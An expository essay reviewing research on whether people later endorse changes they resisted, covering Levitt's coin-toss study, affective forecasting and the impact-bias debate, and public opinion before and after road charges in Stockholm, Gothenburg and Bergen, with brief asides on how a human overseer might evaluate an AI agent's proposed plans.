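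The coin toss in Levitt's study divided people at random, so before the toss, those who would get heads were on average just like those who would get tails, including in ways that no survey measures. Any later difference in happiness between the two groups must therefore come from the toss, from chance, or from differences in who answered the surveys. Comparing people who made a change with people who did not, without a coin toss, could be misleading. Someone who quits a job may already have a better one lined up, and would then be happier than someone who stays even if quitting itself does no good. People who made changes in Levitt's study were also younger, poorer, less educated and less likely to be married than those who did not.

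Most people did not let the coin change their decision, so Levitt divided the difference in happiness by the difference in behaviour. On important questions after six months, people who got heads were 11.2 percentage points more likely to have made the change, and his estimates imply that they were about 0.24 points happier on a 10-point scale. If the coin affected happiness only by causing changes, each extra change added

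0.24 / 0.112 ≈ 2.1 points.

This estimate applies to people so undecided that a coin toss could sway them. The table shows it alongside the simpler comparison of people who did and did not make a change.

| Difference in happiness (points out of 10) | After two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Important decisions, simple comparison | +0.78 | +1.01 |
| Important decisions, estimated from the coin | +0.55 | +2.15 |
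| Less important decisions, simple comparison | +0.21 | +0.19 |
| Less important decisions, estimated from the coin | −0.07 | −0.08 |

Of the four estimates from the coin, only the +2.15 is clearly different from zero, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.4. The simple comparison can be badly misleading. For all decisions together, people who made a change were 0.45 points happier after two months than those who didn't, but the estimate from the coin is just 0.04. In an earlier working paper, Levitt reported that chance was unlikely to explain this difference.

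People who are truly undecided should on average do equally well whichever way the coin lands. But those who were pushed toward a major change ended up happier, which suggests that they had been too cautious. This is direct evidence that people were later glad of plans they would otherwise have refused. The results for single questions, however, are too imprecise to guide anyone's decision. The estimated gain in happiness from quitting a job is 5.2 points out of 10, with a plausible range from less than 1 to nearly 10.

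Levitt also asked people after two months whether they had made the correct decision. Those who had made a change because of the coin toss were much more likely to say yes, even for less important decisions, where the change had not made them measurably happier. Perhaps they valued something other than happiness, such as having kept to a diet. They may also have been justifying what they had done. Either way, later endorsement of a plan does not always match later happiness.

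The participants were volunteers who reported on themselves. People who like the idea of settling a dilemma with a coin may be unusually bad at making decisions, and so may gain more from a push. Many also failed to answer the later surveys. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six months. The second number is lower partly because the study ended before some people's six-month survey was due. Judging by friends' reports, people who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to reply, which could account for a quarter or more of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six months. Levitt found no sign that happy people were especially likely to reply if they had got heads, the pattern that would most distort the happiness results. Friends also largely confirmed how happy participants said they were. But too few friends replied to test whether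 the changes caused by the coin had raised happiness, so that finding still depends on what participants said about themselves.

### Refusing a large plan described in words

Suppose a town votes on a written proposal to merge its two schools. If voters behaved like Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students, the merger would get about 83 percent of the support it would have if neither arrangement were the status quo. It would therefore need about 60 percent support without the bias to win half the vote, because 0.83 × 60 ≈ 50. Status quo bias of this size could defeat a plan that a modest majority would otherwise prefer, but it could not explain a defeat by a wide margin. A merger that got 20 percent of the vote would have had only about 24 percent support without the bias.

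The bias might well be stronger in a real town, where parents have friends at the existing schools and teachers have careers there. The students also read equally detailed descriptions of every option, whereas the townspeople know their schools from experience and the merger only from a document, which may be wrong or leave things out. Their refusal could reflect attachment to the schools, justified doubts about the document, or both, and none of these experiments separates the two for a plan like this. The reversal test helps with features of the plan that can be increased or decreased, such as class size, but a merger has no obvious opposite.

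Levitt's results are also hard to extend to such a plan. His volunteers were undecided about their own lives, and many of their choices affected few other people. They already knew a good deal about the job or partner they were thinking of leaving. The gains they reported are weak evidence about voters who firmly oppose a merger, or about a change that benefits some families and harms others.

His method transfers to AI oversight more easily than his results do. An overseer who reviews many plans from an AI agent could set aside the ones she finds hardest to decide on, flip a coin to decide whether each goes ahead, and later rate how things turned out in both groups. If things turned out better on average when the plans went ahead, she has been too strict with borderline plans. This would be sensible only for plans whose effects she can undo, and she would learn nothing about the plans she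 refuses without hesitation.

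## Studies comparing predicted feelings with later feelings

Levitt's volunteers may have hesitated because they expected a big change to feel worse, or to hurt for longer, than it did. Psychologists test such expectations by asking people how an event will make them feel and then measuring how they feel afterward. The forecasts are often too extreme, a tendency called the impact bias. Psychologists disagree about its size, and someone who has it can still choose well between two plans.

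### How the studies work

In the between-person version, forecasters predict how they would feel after an event, and a different group, the experiencers, report how they feel after going through it. Researchers don't have to wait for the event to happen, but the two groups may differ from the start. For example, people who can't bear break-ups may work hard to avoid them, so those who have had one may be people who mind them less.

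In within-person studies, the same people predict how they will feel and later report how they do feel. This avoids comparing different groups of people, but researchers usually lose touch with some participants, and making a forecast might influence the later answer.

### Break-ups, tenure and student housing

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, compared some students' predictions with the happiness of others who had been through the event. They asked 532 students at the University of Texas at Austin to rate their general happiness from 1 to 7. On average, the 194 students who had never been through a break-up predicted a rating of 3.89 two months after one. But the 36 students who had broken up with someone in the past two months averaged 5.42, about the same as the forecasters' current average of 5.27. Forecasts about finding a partner were much more accurate. Single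 students predicted an average rating of 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students in relationships averaged between 5.7 and 5.9.

Some of the 36 had presumably ended the relationship themselves, while the forecasters may have imagined being left. The second study looked at tenure, the permanent post that American universities grant or refuse after a trial period. This avoided the problem because hardly anyone wants to be refused. Thirty-three assistant professors predicted how happy they would be after either decision, and 67 former assistant professors reported how happy they were.

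| Decision and time since | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Granted, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 (25 people) |
| Refused, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 (7 people) |
| Granted, years 6 to 10 | 5.65 | 5.82 (22 people) |
| Refused, years 6 to 10 | 4.97 | 5.23 (13 people) |

The professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years, but those who had been approved and those who had been refused differed by only 0.5. The professors knew they would eventually get over a refusal but thought it would take longer than it did. However, this finding is based on only seven people, and those who dreaded a refusal most may have worked hardest to avoid one.

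In the third study, Gilbert and colleagues questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas, then reached 25 of the same voters by telephone a month later. Supporters of the defeated candidate, Ann Richards, had expected their happiness to fall from 5.00 to 4.07 if she lost, but it was 5.33. Their average rating of how good a governor her opponent, George W. Bush, would be also rose from 2.93 to 3.60 out of 7, which they had not expected. Bush had not yet taken office, so nothing he did as governor can explain the change.

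A student housing lottery allows a better comparison because it assigns houses by chance. In *Location, Location, Location* (2003), Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied students who were assigned this way to houses for their remaining years at university. The students expected to be much happier in a desirable house than in an undesirable one, but those in desirable houses were later about as happy as the rest. They had based their forecasts largely on location and buildings, which varied a lot between houses, and too little on social life, which varied less. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues calculated that the forecasts were too extreme by about one standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research.

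Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) found a similar result for illness. They compared 49 patients on hemodialysis, a treatment that cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, with 49 similar healthy people. For a week, all of them carried a handheld computer that prompted them to report their mood at intervals. The patients' moods were not detectably worse than those of the healthy group, who had predicted that dialysis would make them much less happy. The patients' average leaves out anyone too ill or unhappy to take part. Levine and colleagues give the study an overall effect of only 0.15 standard deviations, but this figure may combine several comparisons, so it doesn't show how wrong the healthy group's forecast was.

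### Why forecasts are too extreme

Wilson and Gilbert (2005) attribute part of the bias to focalism, the tendency to overestimate how much one will think about an event and underestimate the effect of everything else. A football fan who imagines how he will feel after a defeat thinks only about the match, and overlooks the work deadline and car repair that will also affect his mood that week.

In 2000, Wilson, Gilbert and three colleagues studied how well college football fans predicted their feelings after a match. As Levine and colleagues describe it, some fans first wrote down how much time they would spend on ordinary activities in the days after the match, such as going to class and eating with friends. These fans made more moderate forecasts than the others, but still too extreme. Fans also overestimated how much they would think about the result, which helped explain the size of their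 errors.

People also fail to foresee how well they will cope. After a setback, they find reasons why it was not so bad or not their fault, often without noticing. Gilbert and colleagues call this the psychological immune system, and they call the failure to anticipate it immune neglect.

In one experiment, researchers invited 91 women students to apply for a $25 job giving opinions on products. Half the applicants believed that one business student would decide, using questions of doubtful relevance. The other half believed that three would decide, using relevant questions, and would reject an applicant only if they all independently agreed. The researchers then rejected everyone. One person's decision should be easier to dismiss as unfair, but applicants did not take this into account when predicting their feelings. Both groups expected to be about 2 points less happy ten minutes after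 a rejection, on a 10-point scale. Those rejected by the panel were 1.26 points less happy, while those rejected by one person were as happy as they had been at the start.

A separate group that made no forecasts reported similar feelings, so forecasting had not changed the later answers. The evidence for immune neglect was weaker than these averages suggest. The researchers' planned comparisons supported it, but a broader test of whether forecasts and feelings diverged over time depending on how fair the decision was did not reach statistical significance.

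People cope with bad events but don't make a similar effort to feel better about good ones, so immune neglect should exaggerate fears more than hopes. It apparently did in the first three studies. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the maximum), the average effect was about 0.4 for bad events and at most 0.12 for good ones.

Mispredicted feelings may also explain some loss aversion. In 2006, Deborah Kermer, Erin Driver-Linn, Wilson and Gilbert reported that people expected losses in a gambling task to affect them more than equal gains, but that the losses hurt less than they had predicted. The resident who opposed closing her street may also be wrong about how much she will miss her parking space. In the earlier model, she knew all the relevant facts, so further information could not help. But if she has mispredicted her feelings, hearing from people whose streets have already been closed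 could change her mind.

A forecaster may also imagine the wrong event. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of going blind, which could mean losing one's sight slowly to a condition present from birth or suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire. Someone who reads a one-paragraph plan has to fill in many such details and may predict her feelings about a version that never happens.

### Do people misunderstand the question?

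In most of these studies, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later, the researcher asks how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people interpret the first question as being about how they will feel when they think of the event. If so, their predictions and later reports are about different feelings.

People's everyday moods after an event can be very different from their feelings about the event itself. In one study that Levine and colleagues cite, people recorded their moods in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months later, their everyday moods were the same as before the attacks, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when researchers asked about the attacks.

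Levine and colleagues asked 394 students to predict how happy they would be if Barack Obama won the 2008 presidential election. In the three days after he won, some students rated their general happiness and others rated their happiness about his victory. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, had predicted a rating of about 3 on a 9-point scale. This was 1.44 standard deviations below their general happiness but almost exactly matched their happiness about the victory. Obama's supporters had overestimated their general happiness by 0.48 standard deviations but were slightly happier about the victory than they had predicted.

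Another group of students answered the general question about a future election and then explained how they had understood it. Depending on the wording of the options, 75 or 81 percent said they had taken it to be about the election result.

In another experiment, students predicted how they would feel after an exam. Some first answered two extra questions about how they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students whose grade was worse than they had expected, the average forecast of general happiness was 1.94 points too low without the extra questions and 0.63 points too low with them. Misunderstanding of the forecasting question therefore seems to explain much but not all of the bias in this experiment.

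Levine and colleagues combined 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. On average, predicted feelings were more extreme than reported ones by 0.55 standard deviations, but the size of the difference depended on what researchers asked afterward and when.

| Question asked afterward | Asked immediately | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| How happy are you in general? | 0.16 | 0.80 |
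| How happy are you about the event? | −0.01 | 0.37 |

In their reply, *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert objected that this analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others, miscoded some results and averaged together conditions that researchers had designed to have opposite effects. They calculated that the two figures in the bottom row should be about 0.50 and 0.53. They also suggested that taking a general question to be about the event could be a form of focalism, and that the extra exam questions may have worked by making students focus less on their grade.

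In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied that even if one accepted the changes, the impact bias was still largest for general questions after a delay. Students who had answered the extra exam questions expected to think about their grade as much as other students did, which counts against the focalism explanation.

They then repeated an experiment from *Immune Neglect* in which people read about the death of a child. Forecasters read a summary and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, averaging 4.92 on a 9-point scale. People who rated their feelings immediately after reading it averaged 4.33, but this difference could have been due to chance. Another group, who rated their feelings after reading the article and then watching a neutral video for two minutes, averaged only 2.93. People predicted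 their initial distress quite well but not how quickly it would fade.

The controlled experiments favour Levine and colleagues' claim that the wording matters. The two sides' calculations for questions about the event differ too much to settle how accurate people are when they understand what they are predicting. The bias also appears where misunderstanding is unlikely. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2020) used a survey that followed the same people for years and asked how satisfied they expected to be with their lives in five years. Moving into a home they had bought was associated with higher life satisfaction, but buyers overestimated the long-term gain. Their forecasts were about life as a whole, so they probably weren't just predicting how they would feel when they thought about the house.

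The wording of the question matters for plans because someone who says afterward whether she is glad of a plan is describing her feelings about the event. McCain's supporters correctly predicted that they would still be unhappy about Obama's victory, even though their general happiness had hardly suffered. People can therefore overestimate an event's effect on their mood and still be right about whether they will endorse it. But they can mispredict their opinions too. Richards's supporters warmed to Bush within a month, more than they had expected to.

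### Wrong about the size, right about the order

Suppose an overseer expects plan A to improve her working life by 6 points and plan B by 4, but the true gains are half as large. She still picks the better plan. But if adopting either plan has drawbacks equal to 2.5 points, she will think both are worth adopting, when only A is. Overestimating every plan's benefits by the same proportion does no harm when she has to pick one, but it can mislead her about whether to adopt any plan at all.

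Exaggerating some feelings more than others is worse than exaggerating them all equally, because it can lead someone to refuse a plan she would have endorsed. Suppose she correctly rates a plan's benefit at 5 but rates its drawback at 6 because she doesn't foresee how well she will cope with it. She refuses the plan, even though the drawback would have felt like a 3.

People are good at predicting whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, according to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review of this research. Wilson and Gilbert also accept that people often know which of two options will be more pleasant, even if they misjudge how much more pleasant it will be and for how long. The home buyers, for example, correctly predicted the direction of the effect on their feelings and misjudged only its size.

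Studies often report correlations between forecasts and later feelings. These correlations measure whether people who predict more happiness than others end up happier than others, and are weak evidence of whether each person could pick the better of two jobs. A meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling, which Levine and colleagues cite, found an average correlation of 0.28 across 16 studies. In the Obama study, the correlation was 0.30 for general happiness and 0.89 for happiness about the victory. The study covered supporters of both candidates, so much of the second correlation reflects that Obama's supporters were happier about his victory than McCain's were. For exam grades, where there were no opposing camps, the correlation for feelings about the grade was only 0.31.

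To test whether people rank options correctly, researchers would need the same person to try several, which is easy with snacks and nearly impossible with careers. Random assignment is the next best method. The housing lottery results are discouraging, since students strongly preferred some houses to others, but the house they got made little difference to their happiness. The order can even reverse through the region-beta paradox, listed by Happier Lives Institute, in which intense feelings fade faster than mild ones. A person may recover fully from a bitter dispute with a builder but remain mildly annoyed for years by a badly placed light switch. An overseer choosing between a plan with one serious disruption and one with a small permanent nuisance should therefore be less confident in her first reaction than an overseer choosing between a large and a small improvement of the same kind.

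### Wanting the option to change one's mind

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) found a case in which most people preferred the option that would leave them less satisfied. They taught Harvard students to take and develop photographs. Each student made two prints, kept one and gave up the other. Some could swap prints during the next few days, while others could not change their choice.

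Students chose one print to keep and gave up another. Those whose choice was final came to like their print more, relative to the one they had given up, than those who could still swap. The difference remained about a week later, when nobody could swap any more. Only one student had swapped. Another group, who predicted their feelings just after choosing, did not expect the chance to swap to affect how they felt.

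In a second experiment, 60 students chose between two art posters before learning whether they could exchange them, so that knowing a choice was final could not make them choose more carefully. Fifteen minutes later, students whose choice was final ranked their poster about 0.7 of a place higher among the nine on show than they had before. Students who could exchange theirs at any time in the next month ranked it no higher than before. Gilbert and Ebert then described both versions to other students, most of whom said they would rather take part in the one that let them change their minds.

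Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people start making the best of a result only when they are stuck with it. The samples were small, and a poster is trivial compared with a house or a deleted folder. The students also had good reason to want the option, since being able to undo a serious mistake can easily be worth a little satisfaction. But the effect complicates comparisons of later endorsement, because if people rate an irreversible plan slightly higher than a reversible one, part of the difference may come from being unable to undo it.

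### Using someone else's experience as a forecast

A person can predict how an event will feel by asking someone who has been through it. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009) tested this with women students who were about to have a five-minute speed date. According to Time, each woman saw either the man's profile and photograph or only a rating from another woman who had dated him. She predicted how much she would enjoy the date and rated it afterward. The women who saw only the rating made more accurate predictions. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted their reactions to another student's evaluation of them, had the same result.

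Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* puts the improvement at 30 to 60 percent. But both the participants and independent judges thought information about the event would be the better guide. Time reports that people still preferred their own predictions after seeing how poor these were. According to the subtitle of *Predicting What We Will Like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015), asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend.

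Another person's report already includes the coping and distractions that forecasters overlook. But it reflects that person's tastes, and Harvard Magazine notes that the method fails when people's reactions vary widely. A simple model shows where the limit lies. Suppose each person's enjoyment of something is a shared average plus a personal difference, and the personal differences have a standard deviation of *s*. If someone uses the average of *n* other people's ratings as a forecast, the average squared error is

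*s*² × (1 + 1/*n*).

If her own forecast is 1.5 points too high on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, its average squared error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25.

| How much people differ | One other person's rating | Average of ten ratings | Her own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.25 |
| *s* = 2 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 3.25 |

A stranger's report of how an experience felt predicts a person's feelings about it better than her own forecast does, provided people react to it similarly. When reactions vary widely, even ten strangers' reports are no more accurate than her forecast, and she would do better to ask people whose tastes resemble hers.

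An overseer could use the method when an AI agent proposes something it has already done for many others, such as reorganizing an inbox. She would ask people with similar inboxes how they felt about the result a month later. She should choose them at random, because an agent that chose the happiest users would reintroduce the optimizer's curse. Even a random sample would include only people who had agreed to the plan, and they may have liked the idea more than she does. She couldn't use the method for a new kind of plan, because nobody would have experienced the result yet.

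The overseer also learns little about rare disasters from a few satisfied users. If an agent deletes irreplaceable files for one user in 200, there is about a 95 percent chance that none of ten randomly chosen users lost any. Their reports could help her predict whether she will like the new folders, but she would still need to check what the agent can delete.

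## Road charging: public opinion before and after

The experiments above mostly concerned people's own lives. Road charges allow a similar comparison for a whole city, because politicians have sometimes introduced them against majority opposition, with polls taken before and after. Support usually rose after charging began. But it rose even in Gothenburg, where most residents were worse off, and stayed flat in Bergen, where queues shrank, so a rise in support is weak evidence that a charge was worth having.

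A congestion charge is a fee for driving into or through a busy area, usually higher at rush hour. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues explain in *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2012) that every driver loses in the simplest textbook analysis. Some give up the trip, and the rest pay more than the time they save is worth to them. The revenue would be enough to compensate them all, but they have to trust politicians to spend it well. Drivers fare better on real road networks, because clearing a bottleneck also helps people stuck in the queue behind it who never pay the charge. Still, a driver who opposes a charge beforehand may be right that it would leave her worse off.

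### Stockholm's trial

Before the 2002 election, the leader of Stockholm's Social Democrats, Annika Billström, promised not to introduce road charges. After the election, the Green party made a full-scale trial its condition for supporting a Social Democratic national government, and the national party pressed Billström to accept it. The broken promise turned even some potential supporters against the charge. Opponents pushed for a referendum, confident they would win, but it took place only after the trial.

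From 3 January to 31 July 2006, drivers paid the equivalent of 1 to 2 euros each time they crossed a cordon around the inner city during the day on weekdays, with a maximum of 6 euros a day. Traffic across the cordon was 28 percent lower in January than a year earlier. From March to June it was 20 to 22 percent lower, and congestion fell by 30 to 50 percent.

Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compiles six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charges. In most years, respondents could answer "certainly" or "probably" yes or no, and the table combines the "certainly" and "probably" answers.

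| Survey | Area | Yes | No | Don't know | Yes, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | County | 38% | 50% | 11% | 43% |
| Autumn 2005 | County | 30% | 59% | 10% | 34% |
| April 2006 | County | 48% | 43% | 8% | 53% |
| December 2007 | City | 52% | 28% | 19% | 65% |
| 2010 | City | 50% | 25% | 20% | 67% |
| 2011 | Urban core | 57% | 27% | 15% | 68% |

Published figures for support just before the trial range from 30 to almost 40 percent, largely because they count different people. The 30 percent in the table is a share of all respondents in the county, including the undecided. Excluding the undecided raises it to 34 percent. Börjesson and colleagues give 36 percent for citizens of Stockholm, which fits because the city was consistently about 3 points more favourable than the county. *Long-term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* (2018), which uses the city's own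 polls, puts support at a little under 40 percent.

The size of the rise in support also depends on the starting point. Support fell by 9 points between 2004 and late 2005, while politicians and newspapers argued about a charge that nobody had yet paid. By April 2006, support was 19 points higher than just before the trial, but only 10 points higher than in 2004. Some of the rise may simply have been support recovering after a bitter debate.

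In the referendum of September 2006, 53 percent of valid votes in the city were for keeping the charge. It had been suspended for several weeks by then, and traffic had climbed back to within 5 to 10 percent of its 2005 level, so voters had recently experienced the roads both with and without it. About half of the neighbouring municipalities also held referendums, which had no legal force. Across the county, a majority of the votes cast were against the charge. This total exaggerates the opposition, because the municipalities that chose to vote were ones where polls already showed a majority against. But many people who drove into the city had no vote that counted.

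The parties that had opposed the charge won the general election held on the same day. They had promised to respect the referendum, so they brought the charge back in August 2007 and earmarked the revenue for a new bypass. Support among people with an opinion then rose to 68 percent by 2011, partly because opponents lost interest rather than coming to endorse the charge. The table shows that between 2006 and 2010, the share of all respondents who would vote yes rose only from 48 to 50 percent, while the share who would vote no fell from 43 to 25 percent and the undecided share more than doubled.

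According to the city's polls, support passed 70 percent by 2013 but dropped to 60 percent in 2016. That year, the city's peak charge rose by 75 percent and drivers began paying on the Essinge bypass, a motorway that had been free. Outside the bypass, the change in travel times was too small for most drivers to notice. *Long-term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* suggests that people may have come to see the charge as just another tax, especially as few of them would benefit from the projects it paid for. Support for charging on the bypass, however, rose from 47 percent before the change to 53 percent after.

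### Gothenburg and London

Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in January 2013, mainly to help pay for a package of transport projects. The largest was a rail tunnel whose estimated benefits were less than half its cost. Traffic across the cordon fell by about 12 percent. An analysis after the first year found the charge worthwhile for society overall, but most residents were worse off, and many people on low incomes had no good alternative to driving.

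Hess and Börjesson (2017), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, report that support for the congestion charge rose from 33 percent in November 2012 to 50 percent in November 2013, excluding undecided respondents. Respondents said how they would vote on the charge together with the projects it paid for. In its polls, the national transport administration asked how positive people felt about the charge, and found only 27 percent in favour just before it began.

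In September 2014, Gothenburg's voters rejected the charge in a referendum. *Long-term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that 55 percent voted to abolish it. A poll that autumn found 51 percent in favour of the charge, so polls and votes can differ by several points even when they are held close together. The politicians kept the charge because the referendum was only advisory and they had already committed the revenue. Support fell after they raised the charge in 2015, and kept falling.

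London began charging drivers in February 2003, after adding 300 buses. Hess and Börjesson include London, Milan, Singapore, Oslo and Trondheim among the places where support rose afterward. Some researchers credit London's success partly to extensive public consultation and to politicians who campaigned openly on the charge. In Stockholm, by contrast, voters had been promised that there would be no charge before one was introduced.

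### Bergen, where the queues shrank and opinion stayed put

In 1986, the Norwegian city of Bergen became the first in Europe to surround its centre with toll booths to pay for roads. A newspaper poll found 13 percent in favour and 54 percent against. Within a year, 50 percent were in favour and 36.5 percent against. The long queues people had feared at the booths did not appear, and the authorities could point to new roads.

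Thirty years later, Bergen turned the flat toll into a congestion charge. From 1 February 2016, the price for an ordinary car rose from 25 to 45 kroner at rush hour and fell to 19 kroner at other times. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* compares traffic measurements with five telephone surveys of about 600 people each, two before the change and three after. Drivers' total delay fell by over 7,000 hours a day. But on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), the average opinion of the scheme was 3.85 before and 3.78 after.

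Given the surveys' margins of error, average support could plausibly have risen by at most about 0.1 points, a tiny improvement. Support rose most in the northern suburbs, where delays shrank most, and fell in the west, where drivers gained least. This would be expected if people judged the charge by its results, but with so few districts, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

Bergen's residents had argued about tolls for three decades, and many had probably made up their minds. A protest movement called "Enough is enough!" was planning to run in the 2019 city elections. Stockholm's residents, by contrast, had been asked about something few of them had ever tried. The survey question may also have contributed, because Bergen's surveys asked only whether people felt positive or negative about the scheme, and a person can dislike a toll and still vote against abolishing it.

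### Charges that voters or protesters stopped

Edinburgh voters overwhelmingly rejected a proposed road charge in a 2005 referendum. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (Hamilton, Eliasson and colleagues, 2014) cites research that found low expectations of the charge's benefits were a main reason. Greater Manchester voters rejected a charge in 2008. Both votes took place before anyone had paid, which is when support in Stockholm and Gothenburg was lowest.

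Lyon's experience is a reason not to assume that these voters would have come to like the charges. In 1997, the city opened a new section of ring road with a toll that was higher at busy times. The authorities rearranged parallel roads and signs to steer drivers onto the toll road so that its private operator would earn enough. Drivers boycotted the road, protesters gathered at the barriers every week, and some barriers were destroyed. The authorities eventually took over the road and cut the toll drastically. In a 2011 survey, only 32 percent of Lyon's residents with an opinion said they would vote for a congestion charge.

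These cases make the overall record look better than it is. Researchers can compare support before and after only where a charge goes ahead, and can track it for years only where the charge survives. Politicians may also be more willing to introduce charges where they expect support to grow. So the rises in support in Stockholm and London don't show what would have happened in Edinburgh.

### Did people discover that the charge worked?

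In Stockholm, support for the charge did not move together with belief in its benefits. Belief rose only a little when the trial began, and it stayed the same between 2006 and 2007, while support rose by 12 points. By 2011 belief had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level, but support remained high. Many commentators believed that people had doubted the charge would cut traffic and changed their minds when it did. People who think that a charge works are much more likely to support it, but this comparison between people at one time doesn't show that growing belief caused growing support.

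Eliasson also grouped respondents by their beliefs about the charge's effects. Among those who saw "some benefits", support rose from a low of 35 percent to a peak of 77 percent. Even among those who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. The 2011 figures warrant some caution because many people could no longer remember traffic before the charge. Supporters who had forgotten it might have said the charge had no effect, which would have raised support in that group without anyone changing their opinion of the charge. This is less of a problem for the comparison between 2006 and 2007.

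Hamilton and colleagues cite a study by Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010), in which people in Stockholm thought congestion, parking problems and pollution had fallen more than they had expected. But Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016) found in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* that unexpectedly large benefits explained none of the change in attitudes in Gothenburg. Pleasant surprise may have helped change attitudes in Stockholm, where the early drop in traffic was dramatic, but it can't be the general explanation.

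### Did the costs turn out smaller than people feared?

People in Schuitema and colleagues' study also found that their travel costs had risen less than they had feared. Drivers' reports of their own behaviour suggest that adapting was easy. In spring 2006, a quarter of car owners said they had cut back on trips across the cordon. Eliasson calculates that their answers imply a 5 to 10 percent drop in traffic, but private car trips had fallen by about 30 percent. Drivers had not noticed roughly three quarters of the reduction they had made. Before the charge, people think about the trips they will have to give up, but afterward they barely notice having given them up. This resembles the way people overestimate how long a setback will bother them.

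Relief about costs can explain why drivers became less hostile. Among those who paid most often, support rose from a low of 15 percent to 53 percent in 2011. But people without a car and car owners who never crossed the cordon had no such costs to worry about, and their support rose by about as much. Some of them may have worried about crowded trains, but Eliasson doubts that such worries could explain a large and lasting change in every group.

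Support in Stockholm rose regardless of what people paid, which is hard to explain with two of the formal models. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, the people who change sides are those who were unsure whether they would gain and then did. Loss aversion can explain why a driver first resists paying and later refuses to give up the faster journey, but it explains little about someone who never uses the road, unless she also feels the loss of clean air or quiet streets. Loyalty to existing arrangements also can't explain why support fell before the trial, when those arrangements had not changed.

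### How much is loyalty to the new status quo?

To try to find out what had changed in Gothenburg, Hess and Börjesson used a model that gives each person a score based on how often they pay the charge and on their attitudes to the environment, taxes, fairness and pricing in general. Four cut-offs on that score separate the answers, from "certainly no" to "certainly yes". Attitudes and self-interest affected the score in much the same way in 2013 as in 2012, but all four cut-offs fell. The cut-off for "probably yes" fell from 0.91 to 0.28, which raises the probability of a yes from 29 to 43 percent for someone with a score of zero.

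Hess and Börjesson attribute the drop to people accepting whatever is in place. Using the same surveys, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton found that unexpected costs and benefits, the use of the revenue and changes in related attitudes contributed somewhat, but that status quo bias was the main cause. However, a lower cut-off only shows that similar people had become more favourable. Anything that influenced everyone at once, such as more positive news coverage or relief that the cameras worked, could have had the same effect.

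The rise in support is about as large as status quo bias would produce. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, an option's share was 17 percentage points higher when it was the status quo than when another option was. Support rose by 17 points in Gothenburg and by 19 in Stockholm in the first months. If their formula applied here, the 33 percent support in Gothenburg beforehand would correspond to about 40 percent with no status quo, and to 50 percent once the charge was in place. A clear majority would then oppose the charge on its merits, even though opinion was evenly split afterward. The match may be a coincidence, since their students were answering hypothetical questions about quite different choices, and the formula predicts neither Stockholm's later rise nor Bergen's lack of one.

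Comparisons between cities also suggest that having a charge raises support for it. Hamilton and colleagues surveyed three cities in 2011 and found 68 percent support in Stockholm, which had a charge, compared with 36 percent in Helsinki and 32 percent in Lyon, which did not. After they adjusted for differences in travel habits, attitudes and other characteristics, support in Stockholm was still roughly twice as high as in the other two. But they asked people in Stockholm about abolishing a charge and people in the other cities about introducing one. A single survey also can't separate the effect of experience from other differences between the cities, although support in Stockholm before the trial had been similar to that in Helsinki and Lyon.

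People may come to support a road charge before they experience it. In an experiment by Schade and Baum (2007), people became more favourable to a charge when they believed it would definitely be introduced.

### Newspapers, parties and trust

Before the trial, 39 percent of Stockholm's newspaper articles about it were negative and 3 percent were positive. In spring 2006, 22 percent were negative and 42 percent positive. The coverage may have shaped readers' opinions or reflected them, and journalists and readers had both seen the queues disappear. Coverage can't explain every change in opinion, because support for the charge fell by about ten points after the 2016 changes, which received almost no coverage.

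Eliasson's own explanation is that the charge came to mean something different to people. Few people have firm views on the efficient use of road space, so they judge a charge by what they associate with it. During the debate, some associated it with environmental protection, and others with taxes, broken promises or hostility to drivers. Support fell most among car owners who would rarely have to pay, perhaps because the rhetoric offended them. The referendum then gave the charge legitimacy, and spending the revenue on a road signalled that driving was acceptable. Once every political party had accepted the charge, people could treat it as ordinary traffic management.

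This explanation fits the fall before the trial, the rise among people who never paid and the later growth in "don't know" answers. It is also hard to refute, since almost any change in opinion can be described afterward as a change in what the charge meant to people. Gothenburg provides a partial check. Hess and Börjesson looked there for signs that people had begun to link the charge to different attitudes, and found little. In Stockholm, the legitimacy of the vote, the agreement between the parties and growing familiarity all came within about a year, and the surveys can't show how much each contributed.

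### What repeated surveys can separate

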